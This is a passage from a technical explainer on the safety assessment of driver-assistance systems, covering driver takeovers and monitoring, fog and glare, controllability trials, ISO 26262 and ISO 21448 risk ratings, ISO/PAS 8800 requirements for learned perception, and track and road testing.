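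The drivers corrected the errors, but the danger did not end as soon as they took over. The usual measure is time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. Among 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead, 78.5 percent reached a lower time to collision in the five seconds after the system disengaged than in the five seconds before. The median conflict took 2.1 seconds to resolve, and about a quarter were still unresolved after five seconds. In 40 percent of the rapid-closing cases, time to collision fell below 2 seconds after the takeover.

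In 65.6 percent of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged. This is weak evidence of foresight, because the median lead was only 0.08 seconds and the system often disengages because the driver brakes. A comparison with human driving is more informative. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of how drivers brake after a takeover and used it to simulate how they would have driven in the second before. Drivers were more likely to disengage the system when the car's approach produced more looming (the apparent growth of an object as it gets closer) than the model's. Drivers seem to notice that the car is braking later than they would, although adding this measure improved the prediction of takeovers only slightly.

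The recordings cannot be used to estimate the missing probability N because they include only cases in which the driver took over. The participants are also probably more interested in the technology than the average car owner. Crash statistics, by contrast, omit the errors that drivers corrected, so ten crashes caused by vehicles the system missed could represent a driver failure rate of one in ten or one in 10,000.

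Other assistance may also prevent crashes that a distracted human would have caused. David Harkey, president of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, said that partial automation can improve safety, but he worries that it may encourage distraction and risky behaviour, according to WTOP News' *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026). The same feature can help a tired driver on one trip and tempt an alert driver to look away on another.

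### What driver monitoring measures

Driver monitoring is meant to ensure the first of the five steps. Sensors in the steering wheel detect either touch or the slight turning force (torque) of hands resting on the wheel. Cabin cameras estimate where the driver's head and eyes point and whether the eyes are open. If the driver seems inattentive for too long, the car issues a reminder, then a warning, and may finally switch the assistance off.

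Steering-wheel torque is a poor measure of attention. Some Tesla users interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* forgot to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the system prompted them to take over. Another found it hard to register hands on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off. The sensor can therefore miss a distracted driver who has a hand on the wheel and wrongly flag an attentive one whose grip is too light.

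A cabin camera comes closer to measuring attention, but a driver who is looking at the road may still not have recognised the danger. In the Volvo experiments, 21 drivers crashed while looking at the object, and a camera would have recorded all of them as attentive at that moment. In fog, a driver can meet the monitor's requirement by looking straight ahead and still see only grey. Low sun on the driver's face or dark sunglasses can also make it hard for the camera to track the eyes.

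In the experiment by Paula and colleagues, a reminder modelled on the rules then in force appeared after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel, and an audible warning followed after 30 seconds. At 30 m/s, the car covers 450 m before the reminder appears. In the fog case, the stopped vehicle is visible only within 60 m, a distance the car covers while the driver glances at a phone for two seconds.

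There is stronger evidence that monitoring improves drivers' behaviour than that it prevents crashes. Victor and colleagues found that reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but more than a quarter of the drivers still crashed. Drivers without reminders might have done worse, so the experiment does not show that reminders are useless. On a clear road with a time budget of 7.5 seconds, a reminder that ends a long look at a phone after three seconds could well prevent a collision. The driver still needs to understand that the car may not brake.

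### The driver in fog and glare

Fog reduces contrast for the driver's eye by the same law as for the camera. The driver may recognise the stopped vehicle's faint shape before or after the detector does, but neither can use contrast that the fog has removed. Glare from a low sun also affects both, because the light scatters inside the eye much as it does in a camera lens.

In clear weather, the driver also has time to compare the car's behaviour with the scene. If a stopped vehicle is 150 m ahead and the car shows no sign of braking, the driver has good reason to intervene. For this situation, the braking model that Wang and Zhou fitted gives a deceleration of about 2.6 m/s² at 150 m, which is moderate braking. At 60 m it gives about 8 m/s², more than the wet road allows. These values are illustrative and extrapolate beyond the data, since the model describes drivers who follow a moving vehicle.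 In fog, the driver does not see the stopped vehicle early enough to intervene while moderate braking would still be sufficient.

Suppose the driver is fully attentive and sees the vehicle at 60 m. According to research cited by Paula and colleagues, braking reactions to surprising events in manual driving take 1.0 to 1.5 seconds. After 1.5 seconds, the car has travelled 45 m. It brakes at 6 m/s² over the remaining 15 m and hits the vehicle at

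v_impact = √(900 − 2 · 6 · 15) = √720 ≈ 26.8 m/s

or about 97 km/h. The driver has done everything right since the vehicle appeared and has reduced the impact speed by only 11 km/h. If supervising the automation adds another second, the car reaches the vehicle before the driver brakes.

Swerving takes less distance than braking at this speed, but the driver doesn't have enough time for it here. With a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², the car needs about 1.1 seconds to move 2.5 m to the side. After the reaction time, only half a second remains, in which the car can move 0.5 m. The next lane may also contain a vehicle that the driver cannot see.

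A driver who has already slowed down is in a much better position. The highest speed v from which the car can stop within 60 m after a reaction time of 1.5 seconds follows from

1.5 · v + v²/12 = 60

which gives 19.3 m/s, or about 69 km/h. The table shows the impact speed for three initial speeds and three reaction times.

| Speed when the vehicle appears at 60 m | Reaction in 1.0 s | Reaction in 1.5 s | Reaction in 2.5 s |
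|---|---|---|---|
| 108 km/h | 84 km/h | 97 km/h | 108 km/h |
| 90 km/h | 52 km/h | 68 km/h | 90 km/h |
| 69 km/h | Stops | Stops | 54 km/h |

To slow down before anything appears, the driver needs only to judge that 108 km/h is too fast for the visibility, not to know what the camera has missed. With glare, the driver may have no reason to slow down in advance, because the loss of vision can come suddenly at the end of a tunnel or the top of a hill.

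### Controllability trials

Controllability is the ability of the people involved to avoid harm once a hazardous event occurs. *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic* notes that assessors can study it in simulators, on test tracks or in real traffic. In the simplest trial, ordinary drivers each experience the failure once, and assessors count how many avoid the collision.

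Suppose only a fraction μ of all drivers can control the event. The probability that n randomly chosen drivers all succeed is μⁿ. With μ = 0.85 and n = 20, this is 3.9 percent. If 20 out of 20 drivers succeed, the assessor can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that at least 85 percent of drivers can control the event. For a confidence level γ, the number of trials without a failure is

n ≥ ln(1 − γ) / ln(μ)

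The required number rises steeply for stronger claims.

| Claim, at 95 percent confidence | Drivers needed, without a failure | Chance of passing if 99 percent of drivers can cope |
|---|---|---|
| At least 85 percent succeed | 20 | 82 percent |
| At least 90 percent succeed | 29 | 75 percent |
| At least 99 percent succeed | 299 | 5 percent |

The formula gives 19 for the first row, but 20 is the customary number. An industry code of practice accepts 20 successes as evidence for the middle controllability class of ISO 26262, although that class nominally starts at 90 percent. If one driver fails, the 85 percent claim needs 30 drivers. For the 99 percent claim, a system exactly at the limit would almost always fail the trial. Developers therefore often use expert judgement instead, which is cheaper but much harder to check.

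The calculation assumes that each driver is drawn independently and at random from the people who will use the car. Showing 15 failures to each of 20 drivers does not give 300 independent trials, because after the first failure the driver expects the next. The sample also has to include drivers who are slower to take over. The oldest participant was 32 in Mole et al., 42 in Wang et al. and 46 in Paula et al., so none of these results supports a claim about 70-year-old drivers.

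A result from a clear road does not apply in fog either. With 60 m of visibility, a driver travelling at 108 km/h would crash even if they reacted instantly, so a trial at that speed is unnecessary. At 69 km/h, the outcome depends on how many drivers brake within 1.5 seconds. A more informative trial would start in clear air with cruise control on, let the fog thicken gradually, and record whether participants slow down before the stopped vehicle appears.

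## How to rate the risk

A hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) is the ISO 26262 procedure for deciding how strictly a developer must guard against a malfunction. The analyst pairs a malfunction, such as cruise control that stops requesting braking, with a driving situation. The analyst then rates how badly the resulting event could injure people (severity), how much of the time cars are in that situation (exposure), and controllability. The HARA combines these three ratings, and a controllability trial supplies the third.

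### Severity, exposure and controllability

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
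| 4 | – | High probability | – |

An annex to the standard gives figures for some of these classes. According to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, E3 covers situations that make up 1 to 10 percent of operating time, and C2 means that at least 90 percent of drivers are usually able to avoid harm. Neighbouring classes differ by about a factor of ten, so C1 requires about 99 percent of drivers to avoid harm. The rater still has a lot of discretion. The annex does not specify which drivers make up the 90 percent or what "usually" means, and exposure varies by region, since black ice on bridges is more common in Manitoba than in Florida.

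The next table gives the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) for each combination of the three classes, from A (lowest) to D (highest). QM (quality management) means ordinary quality control is enough. Each cell lists the results for C1, C2 and C3 in that order.

| Exposure | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM / QM / QM | QM / QM / QM | QM / QM / A |
| E2 | QM / QM / QM | QM / QM / A | QM / A / B |
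| E3 | QM / QM / A | QM / A / B | A / B / C |
| E4 | QM / A / B | A / B / C | B / C / D |

The table follows from adding the three class numbers. A sum of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, and anything lower gives QM. Lowering the controllability class from C3 to C2 therefore reduces the result as much as making the situation ten times rarer.

The ASIL determines how rigorously engineers have to work. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) counts 75 software techniques that the standard recommends more or less strongly depending on the level. Independent parallel redundancy, for example, is highly recommended only at ASIL D. The ASIL does not specify how often a detector may miss a vehicle. By contrast, level 3 of the older general standard IEC 61508 requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 10 million per hour of continuous operation.

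### One row of a HARA

Suppose a software fault stops cruise control from sending a brake request while the car approaches a stationary vehicle on a motorway at 108 km/h in clear weather.

For severity, *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which presents a method for analysing errors in driving automation, suggests estimating how much the collision changes each vehicle's speed, then using crash statistics to find the likely injuries. If two cars of equal mass collide and stay locked together, each changes speed by half the closing speed, here 54 km/h. A change that large can be fatal, so the rating is S3. Drivers encounter stationary vehicles in a motorway lane for well under 1 percent of driving time, which suggests E2. A driver who can see the vehicle from 300 m has 7.5 seconds before braking becomes too late, so an analyst might choose C2, expecting at least 90 percent of drivers to avoid the collision.

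| Malfunction | Situation | S | E | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control requests no braking | Stationary vehicle in the lane, 108 km/h, clear weather | S3 | E2 | C2 | ASIL A |

Controllability is the weakest of the three ratings because it depends on what the analyst believes about drivers, and that belief can move the same malfunction from QM to ASIL B. An analyst who believes that 99 percent of drivers would brake in time chooses C1, which gives QM. In the Volvo experiments, 28 percent of drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle, and a success rate of 72 percent would mean C3 and ASIL B.

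In fog with 60 m of visibility, no driver can prevent the collision at this speed, so controllability is C3. But a stationary vehicle in dense fog is much rarer than one in clear weather, so exposure is E1. The sum is again 7, which gives ASIL A. An analyst can exploit this by dividing situations more finely, for example by weather, road type and time of day. Each situation then has a lower exposure and perhaps a lower ASIL, although the car is no safer.

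### The ISO 21448 analysis

The HARA row assumes a software fault, but in our fog case everything works as designed. For such cases, ISO 21448 starts with the vehicle's hazardous behaviour, here its failure to brake, and traces it to a functional insufficiency and a triggering condition. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) found that the standard uses the term "hazardous behaviour" throughout without defining it. They propose defining it roughly as behaviour that can lead to a hazard, and stress that this includes omissions, such as a car not slowing down when it should.

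In one example, a truck has sheets of ice on its roof. The sensors of the car behind can barely observe the truck's load, so the car follows too closely and cannot avoid the ice when it falls. In a second version, the ice is already falling and the car starts an evasive manoeuvre that was badly specified. The first sequence starts with a sensor limit and the second with a gap in the specification, but both can end with ice hitting the car.

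*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how the analyst next decides which behaviours need further work. A behaviour stays in if at least one hazard it can cause has both a controllability class above C0 (controllable in general) and a severity class above S0 (harmless). Otherwise, the analyst drops it. The standard assigns no ASIL, and the analyst does not use exposure in this decision.

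Putze and colleagues consider leaving exposure out a step backwards from the HARA and criticise the standard for giving no reason for it. One advantage, however, is that a rare but deadly situation cannot disappear from the list because somebody underestimated how often it occurs. The analyst still considers its frequency later, when estimating the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all safety measures.

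For every behaviour that stays in the analysis, the developer sets an acceptance criterion for the residual risk. The developer then searches for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, changes the function where necessary, and has to show that the residual risk from known and unknown scenarios meets the criterion. A change can also be a restriction, such as not allowing cruise control above a certain speed in fog.

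### How much risk is acceptable

ISO 21448 lists four established principles for setting the criterion and permits others.

| Principle | The residual risk is acceptable if |
|---|---|
| At least as good as before (GAMAB, from the French) | the new system is at least as safe as a comparable existing one |
| Positive risk balance (PRB) | the system prevents more harm than it causes |
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | reducing the risk further would take effort out of proportion to the gain |
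| Minimal endogenous mortality (MEM) | the system adds very little to the lowest natural death rate of any age group |

The principles can lead to different conclusions about the same system. A system that prevents 100 collisions between cars but causes 10 with motorcycles has a positive risk balance, even though motorcyclists are worse off. ISO 21448 limits this trade-off by also requiring that no known scenario creates an unreasonable risk for specific road users. A system that is safer than its predecessor satisfies GAMAB but can still fail ALARP if a cheap improvement is available.

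MEM comes closest to an absolute limit. As railway engineers usually apply it, MEM allows a technology to add at most one death per 100,000 people per year. If each person drives 15,000 km a year, that is one death per 1.5 billion km. The limit does not depend on how many lives the system saves.

An example in the standard's annexes derives a numerical limit from the principle that needless emergency braking must not be more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. To illustrate with invented figures, if a country's vehicles travel 700 billion km a year and have 200,000 rear-end collisions, the limit is one needless braking per 3.5 million km.

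Betschinske and colleagues call this limit conservative in one respect, since most needless braking causes no collision, but they add that it ignores the rear-end collisions that emergency braking fails to prevent. The annexes also describe how to refine it. If A_H is the acceptable rate of harm, the acceptable rate of the hazardous behaviour is

R_HB = A_H / [P(E | HB) × P(C | E) × P(S | C)]

The three probabilities are that the behaviour occurs in a situation where it can do harm, that nobody then controls it, and that the result is severe enough to count. Suppose another car is close behind in one case in ten, its driver fails to avoid a collision in half of those, and every collision counts. The product is 1/20, so the car may brake needlessly at most once per 175,000 km. This limit assumes that the driver behind prevents half of the possible collisions, although that driver never agreed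 to supervise the system.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires of the AI component

A developer cannot work out how accurate a neural network has to be from an acceptance criterion in collisions per kilometre alone. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the requirements for the AI component, but *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that the specification assumes somebody has already broken the vehicle's criterion down into error rates for that component. The paper argues that this breakdown is missing for Level 3 systems.

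According to Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025, *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*), ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model and the AI system around it, while ISO 26262 still covers conventional software in the same system, such as a hand-written image filter. The trained model needs separate treatment because ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can verify software against a complete specification. Salay and colleagues argued in 2017 that a training set cannot serve as such a specification because it is necessarily incomplete, and that developers must assume a learned component will sometimes fail.

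ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving the component's requirements from several sources, including its task, the range of inputs it will receive, desired properties such as robustness, and weaknesses found in operation. The developer then links each requirement to requirements for the data. Abbaspour and colleagues work through an example for the function that decides whether the car is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed. Their requirements include:

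- less than 1 percent loss of accuracy when the satellite position is off by 5 m, the camera image is noisy, or there is light to moderate rain or fog
- at least 99 percent correct classifications by day and night, and no more than one false classification in ten hours
- accuracy that varies by no more than 2 percentage points between urban, suburban and rural areas
- an alert and controlled deceleration within 100 milliseconds if the confidence falls below 0.80

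The two limits in the second requirement allow very different numbers of errors. The function has to compute its confidence at least five times a second, which gives 180,000 results in ten hours. If each result counts as a classification, 99 percent accuracy allows 1,800 errors in that time, while the other limit allows one. A developer would have to decide whether a single error lasting 20 seconds counts once or a hundred times.

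Even the stricter limit allows one error in ten hours, which is one per 1,080 km at 108 km/h. Abbaspour and colleagues give one undesired event per million kilometres as an example of an overall target. Meeting that target means that at most about one error in 930 can lead to such an event. Something outside the model has to make the rest harmless, and in a Level 2 car that will often have to be the driver.

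When a model cannot meet its requirements, the developer can restrict the conditions of use, add a different kind of sensor, or add a simple monitor that blocks unsafe outputs. Skoglund and colleagues caution that a monitor can take over all of the safety requirements only if it can intervene in every failure mode. A monitor that checks whether braking requests are plausible would not help in our fog case, because there is no request to check.

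### An unsafe control action

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at MIT, starts with how a system is controlled rather than with faults. The analyst draws the controllers, including the driver, with the commands they give and the information they receive. For each command, the analyst looks for situations in which it would be dangerous to give it, to omit it, or to give it at the wrong time or for the wrong duration.

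*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US road safety agency NHTSA, applies STPA and two older methods to a generic lane-centring system. It analyses the commands that adjust the car's position in the lane and the driver's use of the switch that turns the system on and off. It sets out five safety goals for the vehicle and 73 more detailed requirements.

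In our fog case, one unsafe control action is:

*Adaptive cruise control requests 108 km/h while its camera can recognise a stationary vehicle only within 60 m.*

The analyst then looks for explanations. Cruise control may have no estimate of visibility, so it treats fog like clear air. The driver may have set the speed before the fog began and may assume that the car would slow down if necessary. The resulting safety constraint is that cruise control must only request speeds from which the car can stop within its perception range. In the fog case, the limit is the 77 km/h calculated earlier for braking after one second.

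This action is unsafe even when no vehicle is ahead and the detector has made no mistake, so an analyst who looks only for missed objects could overlook it. STPA does not show how likely the action is, so the analyst still needs the ratings or the probabilities.

### Whether the driver can turn a learned component into QM

A learned component that can cause a serious crash may still be rated QM if the analyst expects the driver to prevent the crash. For example, Abbaspour and colleagues consider the hands-off feature mistaking an ordinary road for the motorway beside it. In their HARA, they rate this event S2, E2 and C2 and give the driver's responsibility as the reason for QM. Their ISO 21448 analysis also uses S2 and C2, but it requires an assessment of the residual risk.

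The QM rating is correct according to the table, but not for the stated reason. With S2 and C2, the table gives QM at E1 and E2, ASIL A at E3, and ASIL B at E4. The QM rating therefore depends on the assumption that cars spend less than 1 percent of their time on roads that could be mistaken for a nearby motorway. In a region where such roads account for 5 percent of driving, the same feature with the same driver would need ASIL A.

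Citing the driver's responsibility also counts the driver twice, because C2 already assumes that at least 90 percent of drivers avoid the harm. Controllability describes how many drivers would succeed, and a duty to act is not evidence that 90 percent would. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the controllability classes presuppose an attentive driver, but here the car has just signalled that the driver may let go of the wheel. If fewer than 90 percent would recover in time, the rating becomes C3 and the result is ASIL A, even at E2.

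There is a good case for assuming in the rating that the driver will correct some errors. The recordings by Wang and Zhou show drivers doing so, and the definition of controllability in ISO 26262 explicitly includes the timely reactions of the people involved. Without this assumption, every event at Level 2 would be rated C3, which raises the requirements by one or two ASIL levels and makes some useful features too expensive to build. C3 leads to ASIL D only in combination with S3 and E4, so the table does not support the stronger conclusion in Electronic Design that every safety-related component would need ASIL D without a human driver.

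The stronger objection is that a QM rating should not end the analysis. Of the 36 combinations in the ASIL table, 18 give QM, and in all 18 both severity and controllability are above zero. ISO 21448 would therefore require further work on each of them if a functional insufficiency caused the event. The two standards do not contradict each other when ISO 26262 assigns QM and ISO 21448 requires an assessment of residual risk, because QM covers only malfunctions.

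Abbaspour and colleagues are inconsistent about when that assessment is necessary. Their example's table and their discussion give the condition as C > 0 *and* S > 0, but their explanation of the standard and their conclusion use *or*. Betschinske and colleagues' description supports "and". With "or", an analyst would also have to assess events that cannot hurt anyone, merely because nobody can control them. The hands-off example meets both versions of the condition, so the inconsistency does not affect its result.

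The example also does not show that the feature is dangerous, because Abbaspour and colleagues assume that its residual risk exceeds the acceptance criterion. Their main point holds without that assumption. An assessor can accept a QM rating for malfunctions of a learned component but still has to apply ISO 21448 to the component and, if it contributes to a hazard, ISO/PAS 8800 as well.

### The risk chain

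To estimate the residual risk, the analyst turns the earlier formula for three coinciding events into a rate per kilometre and adds the probability of harm:

rate of harm = r(T) × P(F | T) × P(N | F, T) × P(H | N, F, T)

Here r(T) is how often the trigger T occurs per kilometre, F is a failure of the model, N again means that the driver does not correct it, and H is harm. As an invented example, suppose the car meets the trigger once per 1,000 km, the model fails in one of 1,000 such encounters, and an uncorrected failure always causes harm. The model then fails once per million kilometres, and the rate of harm is this failure rate multiplied by the probability that the driver does not correct the failure.

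| Share of failures the driver misses | Harm occurs once per | Events a year in a million cars driving 15,000 km each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 100 million km | 150 |
| 28 percent | 3.6 million km | 4,200 |

The 28 percent comes from the Volvo experiments and is not a forecast for ordinary traffic, but the risk rating depends heavily on this number, which many assessments estimate by judgement. If the acceptance criterion were one such event per 50 million km, the car's event rate would be well below the limit with the first driver and 14 times the limit with the second.

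A real assessment has many chains. Putze and colleagues criticise the formula in the annexes of ISO 21448 for covering only one hazardous behaviour, although several can cause the same harm, as with the two ways in which the ice can hit the car. They propose adding up all known combinations of triggering condition T, hazardous behaviour B and hazardous event E:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(H | E, B, T)

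The sum is an upper limit for the combinations on the analyst's list, because it counts harm twice when two chains coincide. A trigger the analyst overlooked is left out of the sum but may still cause crashes.

### Why the factors depend on each other

Putze and colleagues found that the annex formula leaves out some of the conditions that link its factors. For example, it makes severity depend on the driver's failure to control the situation, but not on the behaviour that came before it. A collision after late braking is less severe than one without any braking, even if the driver failed to control the situation in both cases.

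The mistake can be large when fog affects both the camera and the driver. In this invented example, nine in ten foggy encounters with a stationary vehicle happen in light fog and one in ten in dense fog.

| | Light fog | Dense fog | All fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Model misses the vehicle | 0.01% | 0.91% | 0.1% |
| Driver would fail to correct | 1% | 50% | 5.9% |
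| Both fail | 0.0001% | 0.455% | 0.0456% |

In this example, harm occurs in 0.0456 percent of encounters, or once per 2.2 million km if there is one encounter per 1,000 km. This is almost eight times the rate an analyst would get by multiplying the average failure rates, 0.1 percent for the model and 5.9 percent for the driver. That calculation gives 0.0059 percent, or harm once per 17 million km. This error arises only because dense fog makes both the model and the driver worse; within each kind of fog, they fail independently. Among the encounters in which the model has failed, the driver fails in 46 percent.

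Betschinske and colleagues describe the same problem for redundant sensors. A developer may credit two channels separately only if they share no failure mode. Otherwise, the developer has to include the dependence in the statistical model. The same applies to the camera and the driver, because fog can impair both.

The factors also depend on the system, so an analyst cannot simply copy them from an earlier car. Putze and colleagues give the example of a system that works only in traffic jams. It almost always has a vehicle in front of it, so it meets some hazards far more often. How often drivers fail to step in also changes with the system. If a developer halves the model's failure rate, drivers may check less often, and the risk then falls by less than half.

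The uncertainties of the factors also add up. If the analyst estimates two factors separately, each with 95 percent confidence, ISO 21448 allows a claim of only 90 percent confidence in their product. With four factors, the same reasoning gives 80 percent.

In the example, halving the misses in dense fog would cut the rate of harm almost in half. Eliminating every miss in light fog would lower the model's overall failure rate by 9 percent but the rate of harm by only 0.2 percent, because drivers already catch nearly all of those misses.

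## How to test the system under disturbance

In the fog example, the rate of harm depends mainly on how often the model misses a stationary vehicle in dense fog. An analyst can guess this figure for a first estimate, but only tests can confirm it. According to Patel and colleagues, ISO 21448 calls for tests of the software, the hardware and the complete vehicle. Developers usually start with stored images and finish on public roads. Rare and dangerous situations become harder to produce on demand as the tests become more realistic.

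| Test | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data from real bad weather | Real fog, rain and dirt in the sensor data | How the scene would have changed if the car had reacted |
| Synthetic disturbances | The same scene at any chosen severity | Whether real fog has the same effect |
| Simulation | Whole approaches, including braking and collisions | Whether simulated sensors and objects resemble real ones |
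| Hardware tests | The car's own computer, with its delays | Whether the input data are realistic |
| Fog and rain chambers | Real droplets in front of real sensors | Long distances and high speeds |
| Test tracks | The whole car, with its brakes and tyres | Anything outside the test plan |
| Public roads | Real traffic, weather and drivers | Events too rare to occur during the test |

### From stored images to real droplets

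In recordings of real fog, the people who label the images leave out vehicles they cannot see, so the detector's failure to find those vehicles is not counted as an error. Suppose 100 vehicles were in front of the camera, the labellers saw 70, and the detector found 63 of those and no others. Its measured recall would be 90 percent, but its true recall would be 63 percent. A satellite receiver in each target vehicle would provide the missing labels.

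Synthetic disturbances, as in the corruption benchmarks, avoid this problem because the labels come from the clear image. A simulation also lets the car brake and computes what happens next. However, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) cites the team's earlier work, in which very similar scenarios gave considerably different results in different simulators. An assessor should therefore repeat the critical scenarios in a second simulator, although both simulators can share a mistake.

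In a hardware test, the car's own control unit processes recorded or simulated sensor data in real time, which exposes delays that may not appear in a desktop simulation. If the unit needs an extra 0.1 seconds under heavy load, the car in the fog case starts braking 57 m from the stopped vehicle instead of 60 m and hits it at 53 km/h instead of 48 km/h.

Fog chambers provide real droplets but are often too short for a motorway scene. The contrast that remains in fog depends only on the distance divided by the visibility. A vehicle 30 m away in 50 m visibility therefore keeps 17 percent of its contrast, the same as one 60 m away in 100 m visibility. But the nearer vehicle appears twice as wide in the image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 m wide spans 60 pixels at 30 m and 30 pixels at 60 m, so a detector can pass in the chamber and fail on the road. Rain tests that only spray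 the windscreen have a similar weakness, because the air in front of the car stays clear.

### Checking synthetic fog against real fog

Synthetic fog can look realistic but cause different detection errors from real fog. To check for this, engineers can park vehicles at known distances, photograph them in clear air and again in real fog, and measure the visibility in the fog. They then add synthetic fog of the same density to the clear images, run the same detector on the real and synthetic fog images, and compare the errors.

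The most useful way to compare synthetic fog with real fog is by the distance at which the detector first recognises a vehicle reliably. Even a 10 m error in this distance matters. If it is 70 m in synthetic fog but 60 m in real fog, the calculated impact speed rises from 28 km/h to 48 km/h.

Tests should also check whether the detector misses the same vehicles in synthetic fog as in real fog, since the miss rates can be equal even when the errors differ. Suppose the detector misses 20 of 100 parked vehicles in real fog and 20 of the same 100 in synthetic fog. If 16 vehicles are missed in both, the synthetic fog probably reproduces what makes a vehicle hard to detect. An overlap of only four is no more than chance would produce, and a developer who retrains the model on the synthetic images may correct the wrong errors.

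Engineers should adjust the synthetic fog at one site and check it at another, because agreement on the images used for the adjustment is weak evidence that the method works elsewhere. The result applies only to the tested camera, detector and range of visibility, so good agreement at 300 m visibility does not justify using the method at 100 m.

### Braking for pedestrians in the dark

Track tests of complete cars are black-box tests. They show how the car behaves as sold, but not why. JRC noted in 2022 that the black-box tests then used for vehicle regulation ensured only minimum levels of safety.

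*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), a press release from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), states that automatic braking for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27 percent overall. Earlier research found no such benefit on unlit roads at night. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested whether street lighting or conspicuous clothing would help. They drove three 2023 SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy that crossed the road from either side. The dummy wore black, white, a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, which help people recognise a walking figure.

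The table shows the average reduction in speed before impact, without street lighting. A reduction of 100 percent means the car stopped in time.

| Clothing and headlights | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, low beams | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black, high beams | 40% | 68% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket, low beams | 0% | 53% | 100% |
| Reflective strips, low beams | 0% | 0% | 100% |

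Street lighting helped in some cases. At 20 lux, the level recommended for US crosswalks, the Mazda's speed reduction for a dummy in black rose to 84 percent, but neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the strips at any light level. Over all conditions, the Honda hit the dummy in 84 percent of runs and the Mazda in 88 percent. The Subaru hit it in 2 percent, which shows that darkness alone does not make it impossible to avoid the dummy.

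Kidd and Spivey suspect that the strips break up the human outline the software expects. They also warn that standardised dummies may encourage manufacturers to develop systems that recognise little else. Unlike fog, the strips make the pedestrian easier for the driver to see, so a driver who is watching the road has a good chance of correcting this error.

The experiment included 167 runs for 78 combinations of car and condition, or about two runs each. A car that hits the dummy half the time would still stop in both runs in one case out of four, so single entries in the table are uncertain. The evidence for the overall pattern is much stronger, because the Honda did not slow in any run with the jacket or the strips, across 12 combinations of clothing, lighting and direction.

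Road workers usually wear reflective strips on fluorescent fabric, a combination that Kidd and Spivey did not test. *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), by the American motoring organisation AAA, covers it. Testers drove four cars from model years 2024 and 2025 at 40 km/h on a dry track. With high-visibility clothing, the cars avoided 95 percent of collisions by day. At night, the same clothing did not reliably help, with effects ranging from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

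When the dummy wore ordinary clothing at night, the cars avoided 60 percent of collisions, compared with none in AAA's 2019 tests. Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) describes the remaining 40 percent as failures to detect the dummy, but a car can also hit a pedestrian it has detected if it brakes too late. The average may also hide large differences between cars, since three cars that avoid 80 percent of collisions and one that avoids none would average 60 percent.

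Speed also affects the results. In IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, which covers 2022 models, some cars with a basic rating avoided the dummy at lower speeds, but none did so in the faster crossing test. Older rain tests show the same tendency. According to Michigan Business Network's *Rained Out* (2021), cars in simulated rain hit a stopped vehicle in 17 percent of runs at 25 mph (40 km/h). AAA's *Rained Out* reports 33 percent at 35 mph (56 km/h) and also says that cars with lane keeping assistance left their lane in 69 percent of runs. The fog case is much more demanding than any of these tests, because the braking distance at 108 km/h is nearly four times as long as at 56 km/h.

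### Motorway scenes and the Euro NCAP protocols

In July 2025, the Chinese car platform Dongchedi published tests of 36 cars with driver assistance in six hazardous scenes on a closed motorway, including an accident scene at night. No car passed all six. Two Teslas passed five, the most of any car.

Scores based on one run per scene cannot reliably rank similar cars. A car with a 70 percent chance of passing each of six scenes will pass five or six in 42 percent of tests and three or fewer in 26 percent. Without a matching run in daylight, testers also cannot tell whether darkness or the unusual scene caused a failure at night.

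Euro NCAP, which rates new cars in Europe, also tests braking for pedestrians in the dark. Its established track procedure requires a dry road, no rain or snow, and visibility of more than 1 km. At 1 km visibility, a vehicle 60 m away keeps 84 percent of its contrast, compared with 17 percent in the fog case. A good rating under this procedure is therefore no evidence that a system works in fog. Euro NCAP revised its protocols for 2026, so an assessor should check which edition a rating is based on and which light and weather conditions that edition covers.

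### How many kilometres are enough

Public roads supply the real mix of conditions, but they require enormous distances. If events occur independently at a constant rate of λ per kilometre, the probability of driving n km without one is e^(−λn). The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

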